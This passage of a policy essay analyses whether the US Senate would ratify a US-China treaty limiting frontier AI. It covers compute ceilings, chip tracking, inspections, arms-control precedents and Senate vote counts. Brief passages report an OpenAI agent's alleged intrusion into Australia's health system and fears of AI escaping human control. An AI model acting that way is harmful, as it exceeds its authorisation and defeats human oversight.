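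The ceiling would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling after three years would match one that needed 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. The draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical staff change the ceiling immediately for thirty days. After that, the change needs the approval of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. The Senate would have no vote on such changes, though the American member of the Council could veto them.

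### Tracking the chips

Inspectors can enforce a ceiling on computation only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that much computing power. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

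Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work operators had declared to check what the chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Finding the chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A government that wanted to cheat could spread its chips among many small sites, although it would have trouble using them together.

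New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine TSMC needs. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

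One of the draft's trade rules would meet opposition in Washington. It presumes that members may sell AI chips to one another, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they went. China could therefore buy the American chips that senators of both parties have tried to keep from it. The United States could still block sales of chipmaking equipment, which require the council's consensus.

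### Limits on research

The draft bans or controls research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better methods would weaken the ceiling. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered computers. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research, but work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue.

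Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough to monitor. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A Chinese official could therefore question an American scientist, possibly with an American official present.

A ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional question that American courts have not settled. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine violates the right to free speech.

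### Inspections, force and exit

A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make at most 20 such visits to any country in a year. But the Executive Council must agree by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. Opponents of the test ban complained that an inspection needed 30 of 51 votes, and under this treaty a single vote could stop one. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by having the two governments use their own satellites and spies, giving both of them all the data the technical staff collect, and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

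Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, with a cyber or military attack on the facility. The draft requires members to assist such measures or at least not to impede them, so the United States would not have to join an attack.

The agreement has no fixed end date. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades, and there would be a review conference every three years. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate with any steps the others took to make sure it did not keep the means of building superintelligence. Senators who disliked the test ban's permanence would find leaving this way harder than simply announcing withdrawal.

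### Who would pay

| Cost | Who would bear it | What the draft offers in return |
|---|---|---|
| No more powerful general models | AI companies, their investors, and everyone who would have used the models | Existing models keep running, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Moving and declaring chips | Cloud companies, universities and smaller firms | Owners keep their chips |
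| Tracking and possible limits on production | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and their suppliers | Sales to other members continue |
| Bans on research | Scientists, engineers and universities | Freedom to work on particular applications, and possibly paid alternatives |
| Foreign inspectors | Data-centre operators, the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Running the inspectorate | American and Chinese taxpayers | Nothing |
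| The American lead in AI | The United States as a whole | China stops as well |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, the risk of leaked secrets and the damage to financial markets. They also concede that a system for watching chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they expect the race to superintelligence to concentrate power more than such a system would.

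The largest companies would lose most, and they have plenty of money to spend on politics. But their leaders have not united against regulation as manufacturers did before Kyoto. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI are among those who have called for more government oversight. By early December 2026, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. An executive who wants safety rules, or a pause, may still object to decades under a limit that GPT-4 exceeded in 2023.

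### Counting to 67

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November 2026 and will hold 56 from January 2027, to the Republicans' 44 (KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026)). The 56 include independents who sit with the party. If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports a treaty, it needs the votes of 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to that number.

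A Democratic majority will choose the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee and control the floor schedule, so no hostile chairman could hold a treaty back as Jesse Helms did. But Donald Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, about two weeks after this Senate's last session ends. Unless he leaves office early, he is the only president who could submit an AI treaty to this Senate, and he could decline to ratify it even if the Senate approved it.

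Congress could pass a domestic law without waiting for the president, but he could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, a higher bar than the two-thirds vote in the Senate that a treaty needs.

### What senators have asked for

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington, 17 Democratic senators and no Republicans signed a letter asking him for a formal agreement with China on frontier AI. They wanted rules for testing and monitoring models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

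The signatories amount to less than a third of the Democrats' new strength, and other Democrats have emphasised competition. On the day of the letter, the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, and two colleagues held a news conference about the summit. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump not to loosen controls on AI chips. In November 2025 Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered a resolution supporting American "primacy in artificial intelligence", co-sponsored by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton (Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025)). In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a letter in which senators said they believed strongly in keeping the country's "competitive lead" while protecting it from serious risks. Some of these senators might accept a pause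 that bound China equally, but ratifying the MIRI draft would mean giving up the lead and letting China buy the chips.

Sanders wants to go further than the 17, but through domestic law. In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before a company deployed such a system. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. The bill would bind only the United States, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might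 gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

Some Republicans also want federal oversight of AI. In May 2026, Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to five senior officials about the "novel security threats" from advanced systems, mentioning Anthropic's Mythos model (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored a bill with a Democrat in 2025 that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing. Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Scher and colleagues adapted its definition of AI for their draft. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

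Support for rules at home does not imply support for a treaty. Banks wrote about the risks of AI alongside the competition with China. After the summit, Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised both leaders for working constructively, but said of AI that "it's very important that we continue to lead" (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*). A treaty that froze AI development would give up much of what he wanted to protect. Some on the right outside the Senate do support a treaty. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to make a strong agreement with Xi and end a "reckless competition".

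### The president and the talks with Beijing

In a speech to the United Nations that September, Trump rejected limits on AI, which he considered crucial to American technological superiority, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Two days after the summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

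The summit produced two modest results, both described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The American side announced a channel for AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promoted beforehand, and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

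By December the two governments still had only a dialogue, not a treaty. A dialogue does not limit training, give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, or give the Senate anything to vote on. It does resemble an early stage of MIRI's proposal, in which the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits they can verify.

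The United States has signed only one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Biden administration signed in September 2024 and the country has not ratified. The convention sets no limits on computation, lets members exclude activities that protect national security, and gives them considerable freedom in how they regulate private companies. Senate approval of it would therefore be weak evidence of how senators would vote on a computation ceiling.

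### What the polls asked

Public concern about AI rose in 2026, but the polls that politicians quote did not include a question about a treaty. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. One respondent might take "moderate" to mean 1 percent and another 30 percent, and the answers don't show when respondents expect such a disaster or what they would give up to prevent it.

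Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, at least close to half of them strongly. Sanders also cited a finding that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Someone could agree with that because they worry about children's safety, jobs or privacy, without ever having considered an agreement with China.

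Opposition to data centres is better evidence of salience because people have acted on it. In November 2026 voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and Giella calls the local opposition a major driver of votes. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without fearing superintelligence. A senator who reads these results as support for a treaty would be assuming that voters who restricted data centres would also reward her for limiting training runs.

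### In what sense the danger is still remote

In the September letter, the 17 senators treated one kind of danger as present, writing that "safety incidents make clear" that unregulated testing and release of AI models threatened national and international infrastructure. Sanders gave examples in a Senate floor speech on 2 December. He said that Australia's prime minister had revealed an intrusion into the country's health system by an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on its own to complete a task. He also pointed to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain and to recent failures in air travel, banking and email. In his view, such incidents could mark "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns", as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports. Such failures also have ordinary causes, so an outage alone is not evidence that AI was responsible.

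These senators no longer see a cyberattack by an AI system as far off or outside anyone's experience. Human extinction, which the MIRI draft is mainly meant to prevent, is still outside anyone's experience, though Sanders, the Senate's most outspoken supporter of a ban, believes it could come soon. He told the Senate that most scientists think AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future", and he quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades. But he treated the danger as scientifically disputed, allowing that the experts' fears might be "misplaced", and rested his case on caution: "I would rather be safe than sorry."

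Sceptics can accept that every one of these incidents happened and still call extinction speculative. Software has broken into hospitals and banks for decades, and the usual response has been better security. On this view, an agent that gets into a health system is evidence that companies test carelessly, and a senator could respond with domestic liability, licensing or stricter testing, none of which would require Chinese inspectors in American laboratories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), before the incidents. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give societies time to adapt. They would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who may build AI, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a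 few hands.

The sceptics also distrust the probabilities. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more, but most put it lower. These figures are opinions that can't be checked against past cases, because no such outcome has ever happened.

The cost-benefit test shows how much disagreement over the chance of extinction matters. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at about $3,400 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent and a treaty removes a tenth of it, the benefit before discounting is $34 trillion, about what the American economy produces in a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same treaty is worth $34 billion. A sceptic can fairly object that, with a loss this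 large, the test would justify almost any expense against almost any imagined catastrophe once someone assigned it a probability.

Scher and colleagues reply that waiting for better evidence is not safe, because developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, and once one exists, a ceiling on training no longer helps. Scher and colleagues also warn that monitoring gets harder as chips spread and models improve. The draft treaty mainly restricts training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. If later models can, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which they say would need more invasive measures.

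For Daines and others who talk about a race, the immediate danger is China. They can agree that AI is risky and still think a treaty would increase the risk that worries them most. The 17 Democrats consider the same rivalry a reason to negotiate. Neither position depends on thinking the danger from AI is far away, but the two lead to opposite votes on a treaty that would stop both countries at once.

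## Does the record predict that an AI treaty would be refused?

People who cite the test ban and Kyoto against a frontier AI treaty seldom spell out the steps of their argument. There are four:

1. The Senate refused both treaties because the danger seemed remote.
2. At least 34 senators see an AI catastrophe as remote too.
3. The costs of an AI treaty would begin at once.
4. Nothing else about AI would lead senators to decide differently.

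If all of these are true, the Senate would refuse. If any is false, the argument fails, although the Senate might still refuse for another reason.

### How much remoteness explains

The remoteness of the threat explains little of the test-ban vote, because the opponents' main objections were about cheating and ageing American warheads. It explains more about Kyoto, since the Republicans who doubted the science could probably have blocked the protocol alone. But Byrd and many Democrats believed in the danger and objected to China's exemption.

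The treaties that passed don't fit as well with the argument that senators refuse treaties against distant threats. The harms behind the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment lay decades away, and the Senate approved both when they would cost Americans little and other countries had accepted limits. The record fits better with the view that senators refuse a treaty when it seems to require a large sacrifice and they doubt that rivals will accept the limits or that cheating will be caught. None of the famous cases combined a large sacrifice with inspections that most senators trusted, so nobody knows how the Senate would treat such a treaty.

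Remoteness did have an indirect effect, because few voters cared much about either treaty and senators could safely vote no. Senators would have less freedom to reject an AI treaty if voters came to care about it as much as they care about data centres.

### What senators believe about the danger

Senators have never had to vote on how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the figure of 34 is a guess, and it became less safe during 2026. In October, two weeks after 17 Democrats asked for an agreement with China, Maria Cantwell of Washington state published a plan for federal safety standards. The plan would cover AI systems that escape human control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Independent auditors would have to examine the most dangerous models before release. Cantwell is the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee,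 which received Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and the new majority puts her in line to chair the committee.

Some people building the technology have also expressed more worry in public. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him alongside President Trump, who called the technology "almost completely good" but added, "We have to be careful."

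But no Republican signed the September letter, and the party will still have 44 senators. A senator can also take the danger seriously without wanting a treaty. Cantwell's plan, for example, is domestic apart from a crisis hotline to Beijing and cooperation with allies. More senators could therefore come to see the danger as near without the treaty gaining any votes.

Legislators who doubt a distant threat may still support a treaty that reduces a nearer one. In 1963 senators could vote for the partial test ban because of the fallout already in children's teeth, even if they doubted Kennedy's forecast about the 1970s. A senator who considers human extinction far-fetched might support an AI treaty if it also made cyberattacks by AI agents less likely.

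### Whether the developers would still agree

An AI treaty would impose burdens at once, but some of the companies that would bear them have asked for limits. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

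A company that has already stopped doing something has a sound commercial reason to support a rule that makes its competitors stop too. DuPont made a similar calculation in 1986, when it dropped its opposition to international limits on CFCs.

DuPont, however, had substitutes to sell, whereas an AI company's next product is the more capable model that a strict treaty would forbid. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that the companies' valuations depend on expected breakthroughs, and contrasts OpenAI's gradually rising limits with the permanent ban that Sanders wants. The MIRI draft would set a ceiling that GPT-4 exceeded in 2023, and that ceiling might stay in place for decades. OpenAI has endorsed nothing that strict, so it would probably keep supporting a treaty modelled on its own proposal but withdraw its support if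 negotiators adopted MIRI's ceiling.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder, conditional treaty. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to submit their models, security and management to audits. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A company that passed would lose little, but senators would be accepting a burden that nobody could specify in advance, because a body with foreign members could later halt an American project.

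Congress could also reduce what a treaty would newly require of Americans by passing a domestic law first. The pause in the House version of Sanders's bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. If such a law were already in force, a treaty with a similar threshold would add little for Americans except the assurance that China had to follow it too. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment when a similar domestic law was already in force. The obstacle is that the president can veto such a law, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

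### Binding China

Kyoto set no emissions limits for China, whereas the treaties that MIRI and the 17 senators want would bind both China and the United States. That would answer Byrd's objection, if China agreed. The two governments have made a little progress. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Chinese state media reported that Xi also wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA notes that the military agreement appeared in no written statement, and neither government has said how anyone would check compliance.

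China's signature would do little to reassure a senator who expected China to cheat. This doubt would matter more than it did in the 1999 test-ban debate. A secret nuclear test would have taught its designers something about warheads, but the AI treaty's supporters say a secret training run could itself cause the catastrophe. They would therefore struggle to argue, as Secretary of Defense Cohen did about small nuclear tests, that violations too small to detect would not matter.

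### What nuclear inspections suggest

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed comparison with arms control. Baker reviewed the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Soviet limits on missiles and the test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

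Weaker inspection systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, at first checked mainly the facilities that governments had declared, and Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones without its inspectors noticing. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, the agency negotiated additional agreements that gave its inspectors much wider access in dozens of states.

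Baker considers rules on AI training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, checked by mechanisms built into the chips. Governments would need to develop ways of inspecting chips that protect secrets at an acceptable cost. They would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers to expand it quickly once they wanted more. Baker argues that with this preparation, the main problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. For example, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid their design. By a rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

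This optimism depends on a short record. No state is known to have built a secret fuel plant while under the agency's stricter rules, so those rules are nearly untested against the violation they were meant to catch. Some violations may also have gone undetected. Baker concedes that governments may accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons if they consider AI a lower priority.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent. It has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). When governments proposed a way to check compliance, the United States rejected it over concerns about proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much proprietary information to protect from foreign inspectors as drug companies did.

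Nuclear inspectors also had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts could check such measurements against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. This is a strong objection to limits on what a model can do, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which inspectors can count. A ceiling on computation is therefore easier to check than a limit on abilities, but computation is a crude measure of danger. A limit on abilities addresses the danger directly, but Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

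OpenAI's proposal is of this second kind. Its first threshold depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and one proposed benchmark is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Inspectors would need access to the model to measure this, and a developer could hide a better model. These limits would therefore be harder to verify than the kind OpenAI has not asked for.

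### Chips that inspectors cannot find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. It divides the work into three tasks: monitoring the chips in declared buildings, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips. It considers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. Inspectors can watch a declared building and, as a last resort, shut it down. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track them or, failing that, halt production. Hidden chips are the weak point. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but it identified the buildings housing only about 15 percent. Epoch was looking only for large sites, mostly in public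 records, so governments with spies and satellites should do better.

The difficulty is detecting small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres with at least about 10,000 H100 chips and may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft would require owners to declare any cluster with more than 16. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in under two weeks and reach 10^25, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in about four months. But they would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the level at which the Biden administration had required American companies to report their training runs. A hidden site of this size could therefore break the treaty easily without overtaking the best existing models. Supporters of the test ban drew a similar distinction between detectable tests and significant ones.

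Better methods would weaken that reassurance. If the computation needed for a given ability continued to fall by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after two years the same 1,000 chips could match today's 10^26 run in about four months. Their draft therefore bans research into such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Inspectors could monitor both chips and researchers, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the field. But AI systems will probably take over part of the research, and inspectors would then learn less by watching people.

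If governments can track every new chip, they only need to find hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. This is a reason to register chips early, before hiding them becomes worthwhile.

### An agreement that becomes harder to police

Even with good inspections, an agreement may not last long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that both pause frontier development when one is six months behind the other. Each country wants to know how long it would have to respond if the other secretly resumed.

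At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips, and in the example computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months. The less time a country has to react, the more monitoring it needs to discourage cheating, and the agreement stops being worthwhile when the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. In the example, this happens in the nineteenth month, when the catch-up time falls to about 6.9 months.

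| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not viable from the start |

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about how each government values its position. The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because it requires only that chips accumulate while development stands still. A treaty that also limited chip production, as the MIRI draft might, would slow the process.

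### What is left of the argument

The case for expecting a refusal is stronger if it doesn't rely on the threat being distant. From 2027 a treaty will need about 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it. In the famous cases, the Senate has never approved a treaty that imposed large new burdens while many senators doubted that inspectors would catch cheating. A strict AI treaty such as the MIRI draft would impose large burdens, and even its authors doubt that governments could find small hidden sites. The Senate would very probably refuse such a treaty if it voted soon.

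This conclusion doesn't depend on how near senators think the danger is. It is narrower than the original argument because it predicts the defeat only of strict treaties with weak inspections. A conditional treaty that followed an existing American law would look more like Kigali than Kyoto. The prediction is also of little use for the next two years. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty would more likely fail because he never submitted it to the Senate than because senators rejected it.

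A disaster could also change the votes. Governments accepted stricter nuclear inspections only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. But a disaster would help a treaty most if negotiators already had a text and inspectors already knew how to do their work, which is partly why Baker recommends the limited early system. Drafters can therefore do useful work before a treaty has the votes to pass, and past treaties suggest several ways to do so.

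### Equal obligations

The Byrd-Hagel resolution is the clearest reason to give the United States and China the same limits from the same date. Equal treatment also helped in the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers reportedly eased this fear by opening their own commercial plants to inspectors.

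Equal rules would still impose unequal burdens. The United States would give up its lead, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts at about seven months. China would have to accept staying behind, and it might ask for something in return, such as the American chips that the MIRI draft would let it buy. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and discouraging it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip sales might win China's consent, but they would make the treaty harder to police, and senators who want tight export controls would object to them.

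### Inspections that work before the vote

Opponents of the test ban could argue in 1999 that nobody had shown the inspections would work. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this argument by testing inspections first. The precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It went unratified for years partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new inspection rules, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0.

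An equivalent for AI would be a trial at one data centre in each country, where foreign inspectors would try to establish what the chips had been doing without seeing the code. A small trial could lead to larger ones, as happened when the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 and later extended them to long-range ones.

Such a trial would show only that inspectors can monitor a site they know about, and the doubt most likely to decide a senator's vote is whether there are hidden ones. It also takes time, as the 1974 treaty took 16 years to enter into force.

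### Conditions, sponsors and payments

Senators are likely to demand conditions, and it is better for negotiators to learn them while the text can still change. Byrd and Hagel announced theirs before Kyoto, and the administration made the mistake of signing a treaty that did not meet them. Some conditions are easy to accept. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, thought the treaty no longer needed an exchange of data from missile test flights, but some senators were determined to have it, so the negotiators put it in. For AI, the 17 Democrats have already asked for technological verification, and Republicans would probably want strict terms on chip sales.

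The weakness of early conditions is that opponents can write them too. Senators who want no treaty can demand terms that China will never accept, as some tried to do with the Soviet Union in 1963. An early demand is also harder to drop than a late amendment.

A treaty also needs a senior sponsor from the party that distrusts it. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, sponsored New START in this way in 2010. His refusal to support the test ban in 1999 had badly damaged it, because other Republicans relied on his knowledge of arms control. A model by Kreps and colleagues suggests that the best sponsor is a hawk who knows the subject. The Republican senators Josh Hawley and Jim Banks want federal oversight of AI, but neither has supported a treaty. Even an interested senator may take the concessions and then vote no, as Jon Kyl did on New START.

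By the same model, Trump could be the most persuasive sponsor, though he has so far shown no wish to sign an AI treaty with China. If a president who dislikes regulation and wants American supremacy signed one, Republican senators would have good reason to believe that he expected China to comply.

Obama's promise of about $85 billion for nuclear modernisation is the model for side payments. It helped win votes for New START, but it also offset part of what the treaty achieved. A similar promise for AI could do more harm. Money for new military data centres would speed up the accumulation of chips, which shortens an agreement's life in Gan's model. Money for monitoring and verifiable safety research would lengthen it. Drafters could strengthen the treaty by offering senators laboratories and inspectors' equipment for their states, though a senator who wants the United States to win the race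 with China may not accept this as compensation.

### Exit clauses

Republicans disliked the test ban partly because it was permanent, so a treaty that ends or lets members leave should be easier to approve. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements, along with their successors. None has a provision for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most provide only for individual members to withdraw, usually by citing "extraordinary events" that threaten their supreme interests.

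Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely loosen the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match its members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the members should have time to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

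| Agreement | Fixed term | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | None | 6 months |
| MIRI draft | None | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a two-year extension | 4 months |

A short term has its own dangers, because companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race, and its opponents know when to lobby. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the naval powers' battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, the treaty expired two years later, and a naval arms race followed. Withdrawal clauses have also done damage. George W. Bush used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and governments still dispute whether North Korea's withdrawal from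 the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

Senators would probably prefer Finke's terms to MIRI's because they leave the United States more freedom. But easy exit also makes the treaty less valuable to senators, because China could leave as easily. Finke's five-year term is also longer than the pause lasts in any version of Gan's example above, so a government might have reason to leave before the term ended.

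### Waiting for the votes

The simplest lesson from the Senate's 1999 rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty is to count supporters before demanding a vote. The Clinton administration had done this with the chemical weapons treaty, postponing a vote in 1996 and winning one in 1997.

Postponement can last indefinitely, though, and the Senate has never taken up the test ban again. Senators also faced a deadline on the chemical weapons treaty, which was due to take effect with or without the United States. Drafters of an AI treaty could hardly create the same pressure, since an agreement meant to bind the United States and China cannot take effect without the United States.

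### Treaty time and AI time

Even successful treaties can take years to enter into force, and developers would keep finding ways to do more with the same computation in the meantime. The last column shows how much a fixed limit on computation would loosen between signature and entry into force if the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year.

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Time taken | A fixed AI ceiling would loosen by a factor of |
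|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | 1.2 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | 4 months | 1.5 |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months | 2.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months | 4 |
| START I | July 1991 | December 1994 | 3 years 4 months | 40 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 110 |
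| Kyoto Protocol | March 1998 | February 2005 | 6 years 11 months | 2,000 |
| Comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | Not in force | More than 30 years | Not applicable |

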